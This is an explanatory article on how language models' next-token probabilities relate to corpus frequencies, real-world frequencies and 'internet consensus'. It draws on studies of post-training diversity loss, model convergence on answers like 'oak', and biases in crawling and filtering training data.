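# Does a language model trained on web text reflect how the world is? Text frequency, real-world frequency and the limits of pooled internet opinion

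## What does a language model learn from text?

A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is after any stretch of text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. People often ask it questions about the world, such as how common a disease is, what colour bananas are, or what most people in a country think of a law. In training, the program learns frequencies in text. Whether these match frequencies in the world is a separate question, as is whether the program's most probable answer can serve as a pooled judgement of the people who wrote the text.

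### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token each, while the German *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") takes three. The model uses the tokens so far (the context) to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy model that has four words to choose from. The model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it does the same for "Darwin", because the web has many question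 lists and pages about Darwin.

A model learns these probabilities during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a body of text called the corpus. Where developers publish the details, the corpus consists mainly of Common Crawl, a non-profit's series of web snapshots with billions of pages each, plus more carefully chosen material such as books and Wikipedia. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position in the text, the model gives its probabilities for the next token. The training procedure compares them with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more probable next time. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

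Nobody marks the sentences a language model trains on as true or false. The model can learn arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2". Jurafsky and Martin point out that it can also learn to associate professors with men from many sentences that begin "The professor said that he".

### Why the best prediction is the corpus frequency

Training a language model lowers its cross-entropy loss, averaged over all positions in the training text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 4.6 for one hundredth.

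Take one context that occurs many times in the corpus. Let $f_k$ be the share of those occurrences in which token $k$ comes next, and $q_k$ the probability that the model gives to $k$. The average loss in that context is

$$L(q) = -\sum_k f_k \log q_k$$

A small increase in $q_k$ lowers the loss at the rate $f_k/q_k$. But the probabilities must sum to one, so raising one token's probability means lowering another's. If the ratio $f_k/q_k$ is higher for one token than for another, moving probability to the token with the higher ratio lowers the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the ratio is the same for every token. Since the $f$'s and the $q$'s each sum to one, that ratio must be one, so $q_k = f_k$.

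Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) prove the same result with a Lagrange multiplier in *LLM Biases*, a study of systems that recommend the next item to a shopper. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) derive it in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* by splitting the loss into two parts. The first is a constant that depends only on the text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies. It is zero only when the two are identical, so any other probabilities give a higher loss.

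The constant part of the loss is the lowest loss a model can reach. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) identifies it as the conditional entropy of the text, meaning the uncertainty about the next token that remains given all the earlier tokens. When writers continue the same text in different ways, even a perfect model therefore has a loss above zero, and it reaches that minimum by giving each continuation a probability that matches how often writers use it.

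### A hundred sentences about bananas

Suppose a corpus contains the words "the banana is" a hundred times, followed by "yellow" 50 times, "green" 30 times and "brown" 20 times. (The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out continuations such as "a" or "ripe".) The ideal model gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average loss of 1.03. A model that gives equal probability to the three colours has a loss of 1.10. A model that puts 0.9 on "yellow" and 0.05 on each of the others has a loss of 1.55, although it ranks "yellow" first, as the ideal model does. Pretraining penalises overconfidence, and in this example it does so more heavily than it penalises treating the three colours as equally likely.

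The program's output also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. The model gives each token a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, so over many runs the ideal model prints "yellow" about 50% of the time, "green" 30% and "brown" 20%. At 0.5 the shares become roughly 66%, 24% and 11%, and at 2 they become roughly 42%, 32% and 26%. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so it prints "yellow" every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that always taking the most probable token produces generic and repetitive text, which is why most applications draw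 at random instead.

The hundred items behind the probabilities are sentences, so neither result measures how common each colour is among bananas. On a given day, most of the world's bananas might be green and still on the plant, but almost none of them would have a sentence written about them, while one widely photographed banana might have thousands. People are also more likely to mention a colour when it seems worth mentioning, which is an example of reporting bias. At temperature 1, the output therefore reproduces a mix of remarks, and 30 per cent "green" does not mean that 30 per cent of bananas are green. At temperature 0, the answer "yellow" is a sensible reply to a child who asks what colour bananas are, but it does not show how common yellow bananas are, because a corpus split 98/1/1 would produce the same output.

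A larger or better-trained model would have the same limitation, because the loss compares the model's probabilities only with text. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, illustrates this with three statements about nurses. A nurse is, by definition, a healthcare worker. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true at present. A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which is also statistically true, but it would often be wrong to judge a stranger at a party on that basis. All three reach the model as patterns in the words that appear around "nurse", and Resnik argues that pretraining has no basis for telling them apart. His position paper argues mainly from the training objective, and he grants that a model can produce text that describes the difference. The argument about frequencies needs only the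 weaker claim that the loss gives "the banana is yellow" the same weight whether the sentence comes from a crop survey or a picture book.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, which is not always what a user wants. In an early example that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, since lists of such requests exist.

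Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually has several stages:

- In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict example responses to tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions.
- In preference alignment, people or another model pick the better of two responses, and training makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns a reward for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

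These stages change what the model's probabilities represent. Instruction tuning still uses the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, but that data now consists of example responses. Training on rewards for better answers does not require the probabilities to stay in proportion to what people wrote, and in practice post-training narrows the range of a model's answers.

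Many assistants also use retrieval, fetching web pages or other documents when a user asks a question. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues describe a search phase, which finds documents relevant to the prompt, and a generation phase, in which the model uses them to write an answer. The retrieved text is added to the model's context but doesn't change its weights. If a retrieved page gives an official figure for banana exports, that figure can become the most probable continuation even if it rarely appeared in the training corpus. But the retrieved text still depends on what people chose to write and which pages the search system ranked highly.

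### Four quantities

"How common is it?" can refer to four different numbers, and much confusion about language models comes from sliding between them.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the banana example |
|---|---|---|
| World frequency | How often something is true or happens in a stated population | The share of all bananas on a given day that are yellow |
| Text frequency | How often the corpus has it that something is true or happens | 50 sentences in 100 |
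| Output distribution | How often the model gives each answer to a repeated question, or the probabilities it assigns to the answers | "Yellow" in half of all runs at temperature 1, in every run at temperature 0 |
| Stated estimate | The percentage or range the model gives when a user asks outright how common something is | The reply to "What percentage of bananas are yellow?" |

Nothing in pretraining makes a model's output distribution agree with the estimate it states, even though both come from the same model. The question "What percentage of bananas are yellow?" is a new context, whose likely continuations are numbers, and the model learns to predict them from what people write after similar questions. It does not derive them from the 0.5 probability it assigns to "yellow" after "the banana is".

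A model's repeated answers can differ greatly from the distribution it describes. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose among three options with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Over 200 calls at temperature 1, it chose them 98, 2 and 1 per cent of the time, after rounding. Across five similar tasks, plain sampling put an average of 52 per cent of the probability on the wrong options, compared with 3 per cent when the model only had to write the distribution down. The prompt had supplied the percentages, so writing them down is little more than copying. *BehaviorBench* (2026) makes a harder comparison, with real human responses as the target. There too, most general-purpose models came closer when they stated the whole distribution than when the researchers pooled repeated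 single answers.

Changing the temperature does little to fix this. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small post-trained model that a coin lands heads once in 200 throws, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. The error is in the model's probabilities before any sampling takes place. Jang and colleagues found such wide gaps between the top two scores that recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface they used allows at most 2.

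### Three links that can fail

Between the world and an answer on the screen there are three links, and each can fail while the others hold.

Text frequency differs from real-world frequency when the people who write differ from the population in question, or when they write about some facts more than others. Neither problem shows up in the pretraining loss, which is lowest when the model matches the corpus perfectly.

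Ideally, a model's probabilities would equal the frequencies in its corpus, but Saunshi and colleagues say no real model achieves this, because data, model size and the training procedure all have limits. Long contexts hardly ever repeat. A user's exact question may occur nowhere in the corpus, so the model has to estimate its continuations from similar contexts. Contexts with many possible continuations are also a problem. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) trained small models on artificial text whose true next-word frequencies they knew exactly. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the models' probabilities were less accurate where the true continuations were more varied, and the models gave some of the probability that belonged to those continuations to words that never followed. The researchers found the same pattern when they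 compared a base model of one billion parameters with a sibling of 13 billion, although the larger model is only a stand-in for the true frequencies. If this holds generally, models learn how often each answer appears less accurately for contested questions than for settled ones.

Still, base models come close enough to the ideal for it to be a useful guide. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, meaning that their confidence in an answer matched how often such answers were right. This held even for models with under a billion parameters. However, this evidence covers questions with a known correct answer, and judging whether one has named a book's author correctly is a different skill from estimating what share of bananas are green.

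A model's answers depend on what it learned in pretraining, but also on post-training, the temperature, the wording of the question and any retrieved pages. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and training on human feedback make calibration worse even when they make answers more accurate. An assistant may therefore reply "yellow" all 100 times even though its base model learned the 50/30/20 split exactly, and users can't tell from the replies alone which of these factors caused the error.

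## Does a model output the consensus of the text it was trained on?

People often describe a language model as a machine that gives the consensus of the internet. The argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus.
2. Answers that are common in the corpus therefore get a high probability.
3. Post-training and low temperatures favour the most probable answer over its rivals.
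4. The model's output is therefore the consensus of the scraped text, meaning the answer that writers gave most often.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) argues in *Consensus machines* that wider use of chatbots might pull people back towards a shared set of facts. Pretraining gives common, consistent answers a high probability and rare or new ones a low probability. Post-training narrows many plausible replies to one that people like. Retrieval adds current documents, which can override what the model learned earlier. As a result, he argues, models give mainstream answers on subjects such as climate change, and a user has to work to get anything else. A chatbot also gives one answer, rather than a list of search results from which a vaccine sceptic can pick a congenial page.

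Hausfather's evidence is mostly what he has seen on the social network X, where users put questions to xAI's model Grok. Even Grok, whose developers have tried to steer it towards their own views, usually answers scientific questions accurately, though he doesn't measure how often. By "consensus" he means whatever the data and the later training make most likely given the prompt, not a vote of experts.

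Resnik starts from the same training objective but reaches a gloomier conclusion. By definition, a good language model assigns probabilities close to those of human writing, which contains racial and gender stereotypes and includes misinformation on an equal footing with facts. A model that reproduces these is doing what its developers trained it to do. Resnik doesn't expect human feedback to fix this. The people who rate a model's answers have biases too, so their ratings replace the biases of a huge number of writers with those of a far smaller group. The usual method also penalises a model for moving far from its pretrained state, because without that penalty it can produce gibberish that scores well. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models that produced positive overt stereotypes of African Americans still showed prejudice based on dialect.

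Hausfather and Resnik disagree about whether the consensus is worth having, but both accept that the model's answers follow what people commonly write. The claim to test is the one they agree on.

### A mean, a most common answer and a random draw

Suppose 100 writers say how many hours a job takes. Forty of them write 10 hours, 35 write 20 and 25 write 100. The mean is 36 hours, which nobody wrote. The median is 20 and the most common answer is 10. An ideal base model at temperature 1 draws at random from these answers, so it outputs 10 in 40% of runs, 20 in 35% and 100 in 25%. At temperature 0 it outputs 10 every time, and neither setting produces the mean. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that the mean and the most common value of a model's possible continuations can also be far apart when the distribution has a long tail, so anyone who talks about a model's norm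 has to choose a statistic.

The phrase "averaging the internet" is therefore misleading for a single answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data. At temperature 1, each answer is in effect the answer of one writer picked at random. (Whether the majority is right is a separate matter.)

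Even at temperature 0, the program may not output the most common answer, because it picks one token at a time. Suppose that, of 100 writers, 40 name London as their favourite city, 25 name New York, 20 name New Delhi and 15 name Paris. "New" is the most probable first token, at 45%, so the program picks it, continues with "York", and outputs New York even though more writers chose London. Different wordings of one answer also split its probability, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" begin with different tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gets round this by sampling many replies and grouping those with the same meaning before counting them.

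Some answers may not match any of these statistics. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) compared a model's sample values for a category with the average and ideal values it gave for the same category. The samples were often shifted from the average towards the ideal. Because the averages came from the model, this doesn't show how far the samples were from the average in the training text, but it is a reason to doubt that a sampled answer is just the typical one.

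### Whose consensus?

A corpus has many authors, and they don't all write in the same places. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, express what a model learns as a mixture of its authors:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that author $i$ gives that answer after that prompt. The weight $g(i \mid x)$ is the probability that author $i$ is the one writing in that context, and the weights for any one prompt sum to one. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal this mixture, for the same reason that the ideal model of the banana sentences matches their frequencies.

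In the simpler version that Zhang and colleagues use, every author has the same weight. Abreu and colleagues let the weights vary with the prompt, because a lawyer, for example, is more likely than other people to comment on a question of law. Bayes' rule shows where the weights come from. If author $i$ wrote a share $w_i$ of the corpus, and the context $x$ makes up a share $p_i(x)$ of that author's writing, then

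$$g(i \mid x) = \frac{w_i\, p_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(x)}$$

In a given kind of context, a model's output reflects the views of the people who write in it, weighted by how much they write. The views of people who never write in that context aren't counted.

Suppose 100 writers each contribute the same amount of text. Seventy always state a false view, which they believe, and the other 30 always state the true one. If the prompt is equally typical of all of them, each writer has a weight of 0.01 and the false view gets a probability of 0.70. But if the prompt reads like a textbook, and each of the 30 is seven times as likely as each of the 70 to write in that style, the relative weights are 30 × 7 = 210 for the 30 and 70 × 1 = 70 for the 70. The true view then has a probability of 210/280, or 0.75. Any likelihood ratio above 70/30, or about 2.3, makes the true view more probable than the false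 one, even though the writers' views and the corpus haven't changed. A prompt in the style of a forum where the 70 are three times as likely to post raises the probability of the false view instead.

| Style of the prompt | True answers at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally typical of all 100 writers | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| Textbook, where the 30 are seven times as likely to write | 75% | 90% | 100% |
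| Forum, where the 70 are three times as likely to write | 12.5% | 2% | 0% |

(The figures are for an ideal model, and for answers that consist of one token.)

So if a model outputs a consensus, it is the consensus of the people who usually write in that context. This partly explains how Hausfather and Resnik can both be right. Most people who write about radiative forcing in full sentences have studied it, so a question in that style draws on an informed group. But almost everyone writes about nurses, and no style of prompt selects the writers who don't stereotype them.

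Hausfather also describes a case in which a few words seem to have changed the group. In 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok soon began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making insinuations about Jewish people. Hausfather's explanation is that text describing itself as politically incorrect tends to come with racist and antisemitic views. In terms of the formula, the phrase gave more weight to the authors who use it. This is one incident, not an experiment, and the model had been through post-training, but the result is what we would expect from the formula.

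### Contested answers are harder to learn

Language models are trained to match the mixture but don't match it exactly, and the error is larger when many continuations are plausible. Zucchet and colleagues call this the "curse of ambiguity".

Part of the reason is storage. At the last step of a language model, a layer of weights turns a summary of the context into one score for each token in the vocabulary. If the summary consists of $h$ numbers and the vocabulary has $d$ tokens, the layer has $hd$ weights. Zucchet and colleagues studied this layer alone, with contexts that each have $k$ equally likely continuations. To store one context, the layer has to raise $k$ scores, and each of these changes interferes slightly with the predictions for other contexts. With $n$ contexts in store, the variance of the interference is about $nk/(hd)$. The predictions stay accurate while this is small compared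 with the signal, which gives

$$\text{capacity} \propto \frac{hd}{k}$$

where capacity is the number of contexts that the layer can store accurately. A context with 50 equally likely continuations therefore takes up about as much room as 50 contexts with one continuation each. The researchers prove this up to logarithmic factors. They also show that the summary itself has to be large enough: even with ideal summaries, $h$ must be at least $2k$ for the layer to represent every possible set of $k$ continuations exactly.

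Learning takes longer too. Early in training the error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, falls at a rate of $1/k$. Late in training, after time $t$, it is about

$$D_{\text{KL}}(t) \approx \frac{k(d-k)}{td}$$

which is close to $k/t$ when the vocabulary is much larger than $k$. To reach the same error, a context with 50 continuations then needs about 50 times as long as a context with one. On top of this comes noise, because the model never sees the true distribution, only one sampled continuation at a time. The noise scatters the scores of continuations that ought to be equal. If two answers are nearly tied in the corpus, it seems likely that this can decide which of them a model prints at temperature 0.

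Tests on whole models support much of this theory. In small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), a larger $h$ and training on the true probabilities instead of sampled words both helped mainly in ambiguous contexts. Longer training helped about equally in all contexts. The slow early phase did not appear in these tests, presumably because even the shortest run was already past it.

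A comparison of two base models on real text measured ambiguity by the effective number of continuations, which is the exponential of the entropy. For the banana sentences, split 50/30/20, this number is 2.8. The same pattern appeared in real text, except in some rare contexts where both models could copy the next word from earlier in the text. Shared structure can also help a model with contexts it has hardly seen, so the simple theory probably overstates the difficulty for natural language. Larger models make smaller errors, but some error remains at any size.

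A comparison with human readers gives a similar result. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) tested how well the probabilities that the Pythia base models assign to words match how often people choose those words to complete a sentence. The two correlated, most strongly for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. But at every size, the models' probabilities for the human completions did not match the proportions in which people chose them. Some of this mismatch may arise because the volunteers who completed the sentences were not the people who wrote the training text.

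Because the small transformers gave some probability to words that never came next, their distributions were more spread out than the true ones. If base models in general make the same error, the curse of ambiguity would make their answers to contested questions too varied. Released assistants instead give answers that vary too little.

### How far released assistants agree

For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave language models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The panel grew from 44 models in July 2026 to 105 models from more than 20 laboratories by October. Each model received each prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1, each time in a fresh conversation without standing instructions. This produced 78,348 usable answers, among which Parikh counted exact matches.

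When the models named a tree, 95% of their answers were "oak". "Hammer" made up 95% of the tools, "rose" 92% of the flowers and "Sahara" 99% of the deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer took 58%. Models agreed least on virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%. When asked to "Pick a word", they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

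Models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When a model didn't name ketchup as a condiment, it named mustard 91% of the time. Asking for an unusual answer only partly reduces this overlap. When Parikh asked the original 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of four, but 44% of the answers were "durian".

Models still chose the oak 95% of the time without the one-word format, so the format doesn't create the agreement. It does affect names. Models usually choose "Picasso" as the painter when the reply has to be one word, but Vincent van Gogh is the most common choice when it doesn't. The 87 models from major laboratories agree slightly more than the full panel, so small models aren't responsible for the agreement either.

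Parikh also scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given the answers of all the others. Scores are in bits, and each extra bit means the answers are half as likely on average. They range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol (1.24) and Claude Fable 5.1 (1.30) are near the conformist end. The least conformist models mostly had light post-training or were trained for a particular persona.

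Some of those models differ from the rest only because they sample more widely. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 bits in the main test but 0.94 when Parikh requested temperature 0, so its most probable answers are the usual ones. This fits the idea that low temperatures bring out a shared answer. However, the setting had no effect on 47 of the 105 services, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Users therefore can't adjust the temperature of many of the most popular assistants, and the agreement is present at the default settings.

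The default settings include reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers. Parikh could turn this off for 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with reasoning on.

Convergence on "oak" is harmless because any tree would do, but convergence matters more when a user needs variety. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to use 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports similar skews in other models, and that larger or more advanced models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, didn't solve the problem.

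### How much of the narrowing comes from post-training

Some developers publish a model at each stage of its training. These releases provide the cleanest evidence because researchers can compare a base model with the assistants built on it. Parikh ran his 96 prompts on the stages of three such model families. Jang and colleagues prompted the stages of another family, OLMo-2, to draw from distributions specified in the prompt, and measured the share of probability assigned to the wrong options.

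Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used a wider range of tasks in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They gave 15 sets of prompts, from summaries to stories and mathematics, to 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They then measured how much the 16 answers collected for each prompt differed in meaning. Two of the post-trained lines go through the same three training stages but use different data. The "Think" line is trained on the written reasoning of two other models, and the "Instruct" line on a broader mix.

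| Measure and model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference alignment | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the panel's favourite, OLMo 3.1 32B (Parikh) | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| The same, OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| The same, Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Diversity of meaning that remains, Olmo 3 7B Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
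| The same, Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Probability on the wrong options, OLMo-2 (Jang and colleagues) | 24% | 32% | 41% | 44% |

Olmo 3 loses about two thirds of its diversity by the end of post-training. Instruction tuning usually causes the largest single drop, although it uses the same loss function as pretraining, because its data is much narrower and the model learns to give similarly narrow answers. Karouzos and colleagues found the steepest early drop in the Think line, whose examples come from only two models. The Instruct line starts from the Think line after its first stage, so its path isn't fully independent. When developers skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the resulting versions kept 93% of the diversity but solved only 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

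Preference alignment can narrow answers further. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used various models to simulate populations and compared their conceptual diversity with that of people. Models aligned with human or automated feedback were generally less diverse than versions with only instruction tuning, and no model was as diverse as the human population.

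Jang and colleagues provide the best evidence that post-training, rather than more training in general, causes the change. One descendant of the base model Qwen2.5 was pretrained on trillions more tokens, with no instructions. It put 17% of its probability on the wrong options, slightly less than the base model's 20%, while the assistant from the same base put 54% on them. Jang and colleagues also adjusted a base model's weights by varying amounts of the difference between them and the tuned version's weights. The more of the difference they added, the worse the model sampled, and adding 125% of it gave worse results than the released tuned version.

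Still, a drop of two thirds probably overstates how much variety users lose. Some of a base model's variety is mistakes, and base models often fail to answer at all. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among right ones. The loss of variety among right answers made up 83% of the drop on a test of following instructions and about 60% in mathematics, but less than 10% on one of the programming tests.

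A base model's answers can converge without any post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked base models to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and got varied images, from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, without changing the weights, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and OLMo 3 7B compared it to a thief in 85%. In the mixture formula, a cheerful opening makes it more likely that the author is a helpful assistant or someone who writes like one, and such authors tend to use stock images.

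Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand general examples plus one metaphor for each of five topics. When the added metaphor used the image the model already used most often, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of later answers. When it used the sixth most frequent image, that image appeared in 1 to 12%. The model never adopted a food image, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, although it did adopt the sandwich after five to seven copies. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning reveals and amplifies preferences a model already has. Their experiments cover only five metaphors and a small tuning set, so they don't show what millions of examples can do.

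Parikh's results mostly agree. He took the panel's top answers in each category, about six of them, and checked how base models ranked them. The base models put the panel's favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, instruction tuning left that share at 68% but gave the favourite more of the probability. Much of the effect of post-training is therefore to make a modestly favoured answer nearly certain.

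### Where the shared answer comes from

If assistants only exaggerated the patterns in their training text, their most common answer would be the one that writers give most often. Parikh tested a simple version of this with general word frequencies. The models' top answer in a category was the most frequent English word among their answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for four of the 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. A program that chose among the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would give the top answer 12% of the time on average, while the models gave it 63% of the time. Models tend to give more common words more often, but the correlation is modest (0.30).

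This is strong evidence against the idea that models repeat whatever word they have seen most. It is weaker evidence against the consensus argument, which is about how often a word appears as the answer in a given context. Potatoes turn up in countless recipes, but a writer who needs an example of a vegetable may well choose a carrot. A proper test would count how often the corpus gives each vegetable as an example of one. Fortier and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that corpus frequency alone doesn't predict which metaphors dominate, but they haven't studied the pretraining data directly either.

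Human answers can partly substitute for the training text. Psychologists have asked American students to list members of a category, and Parikh compared the first item on each list with the models' answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. "Oak" was the first tree for 31% of the students and for 95% of the model answers. Sharpening would produce this concentration. But in the 14 categories with complete human data, the models' top answer, counting one vote per model, matched the students' in only five. Students who named a country mostly named their own, the United States, while models named it twice in 820 answers. The students are a narrow group from around 2004, and web authors might well answer differently, so the mismatch doesn't prove that models depart from their corpus. It does show that we can't treat the models' favourite as the most common human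 answer, even for a task as simple as naming a country.

In one case Parikh traced the favourite word to a particular stage of training. The base model of OLMo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts to pick a word. After instruction tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, and later stages reduced it to 2%. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million tuning examples. Some of these contain output from a made-up random-word tool, which returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. A model apparently wrote that output, so the word may have passed from one model to another without ever being common on the web. The evidence so far is only a correlation, and Parikh proposes to test for a causal link by training the same base model with and without those examples.

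## Whose writing is in the training data?

In the mixture formula, an author's influence on a model's answers depends on $w_i$, the share of the corpus which that author wrote. For most people the share is zero or close to it. It is proportional to four factors:

$$w_i \propto t_i \, c_i \, k_i \, u_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the amount of text person $i$ has put on public pages, $c_i$ is the fraction of it that a crawler collects, $k_i$ is the fraction of the collected text that passes the developers' filters, and $u_i$ is the number of times training uses the remaining text. Because the factors multiply, several modest disadvantages can combine into a large one. Suppose two people write the same amount, but a crawler is half as likely to collect the second person's pages, the filters are half as likely to keep them, and training repeats them a third as often. The second person has a twelfth of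 the first person's weight.

### Who writes online

About a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet, so their words enter a corpus only if someone else puts them online. Most people who do use it read far more than they post. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets by American adults, or about 97 times as much per person as the rest.

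Surveys of Wikipedia's editors have repeatedly found that most of them are men. Steve Huffman, chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, described its early users as "basically all 20some dudes" in an interview covered by PPC Land (2026). Reddit now has 127 million daily visitors and a broader audience, but visitors don't necessarily post, and the early users' posts are still in the archive.

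Forums contain some things that people rarely publish elsewhere. Huffman argues that users write about illness and addiction on Reddit because their real names aren't attached. A corpus without such forums would have less of this material, though people who post about an illness may differ from others who have it.

### What a crawler can reach

Common Crawl holds only part of the web. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who says it is "absolutely not true" that it contains the entire web and thinks its share of all web addresses is very small.

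Site owners can also turn crawlers away. A file called robots.txt lists the pages that each crawler may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but research from 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's. The differences were much larger among 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated:

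| Rating of the news outlet | Share that block OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

To look beyond news, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used an older study of websites shared on Twitter by registered Democrats and Republicans. Among sites that both parties shared in similar proportions, 18.5% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7% of sites shared mostly by one party. The gap is new, since both groups of sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler at about the same rate (2.6% and 3.0%) in September 2022, before many sites began blocking AI companies.

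The corpora have changed less than the blocking rates might suggest. In FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of text from the one-party sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. (This is presumably a share of the text from sites with a known audience, since most web pages aren't political.) Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the rise, and partisan sites may have published more. Developers can also keep using pages they collected before a site blocked their crawlers. In FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, over 20% of the text that Common Crawl gathered before 2024 came from sites that now block its crawler.

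The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, so a company with such licensing agreements may have better access to news than the open corpora suggest.

### What the filters keep

Raw web text contains spam, menus, duplicates and gibberish, and developers throw most of it away. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and had 200 billion left after applying simple cleaning rules and removing duplicates. Developers then often apply a quality filter. To build FineWeb-Edu, developers had a language model score half a million snippets for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a smaller program to predict these scores and kept the text with a predicted score of at least 3, about 8 to 10% of FineWeb.

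Developers do this because it improves benchmark scores. In tests by Wettig and colleagues, models with a billion parameters averaged 54.2% on nine benchmarks after training on text selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter, compared with 51.6% without it. But the filter also favours much the same topics and formats as a mixture optimised for MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and that mixture gives extra weight to science, history and health. Matching the filter's mix of topics and formats, without scoring individual pages, retained up to 84% of the improvement, so "quality" here is largely a matter of topic and format.

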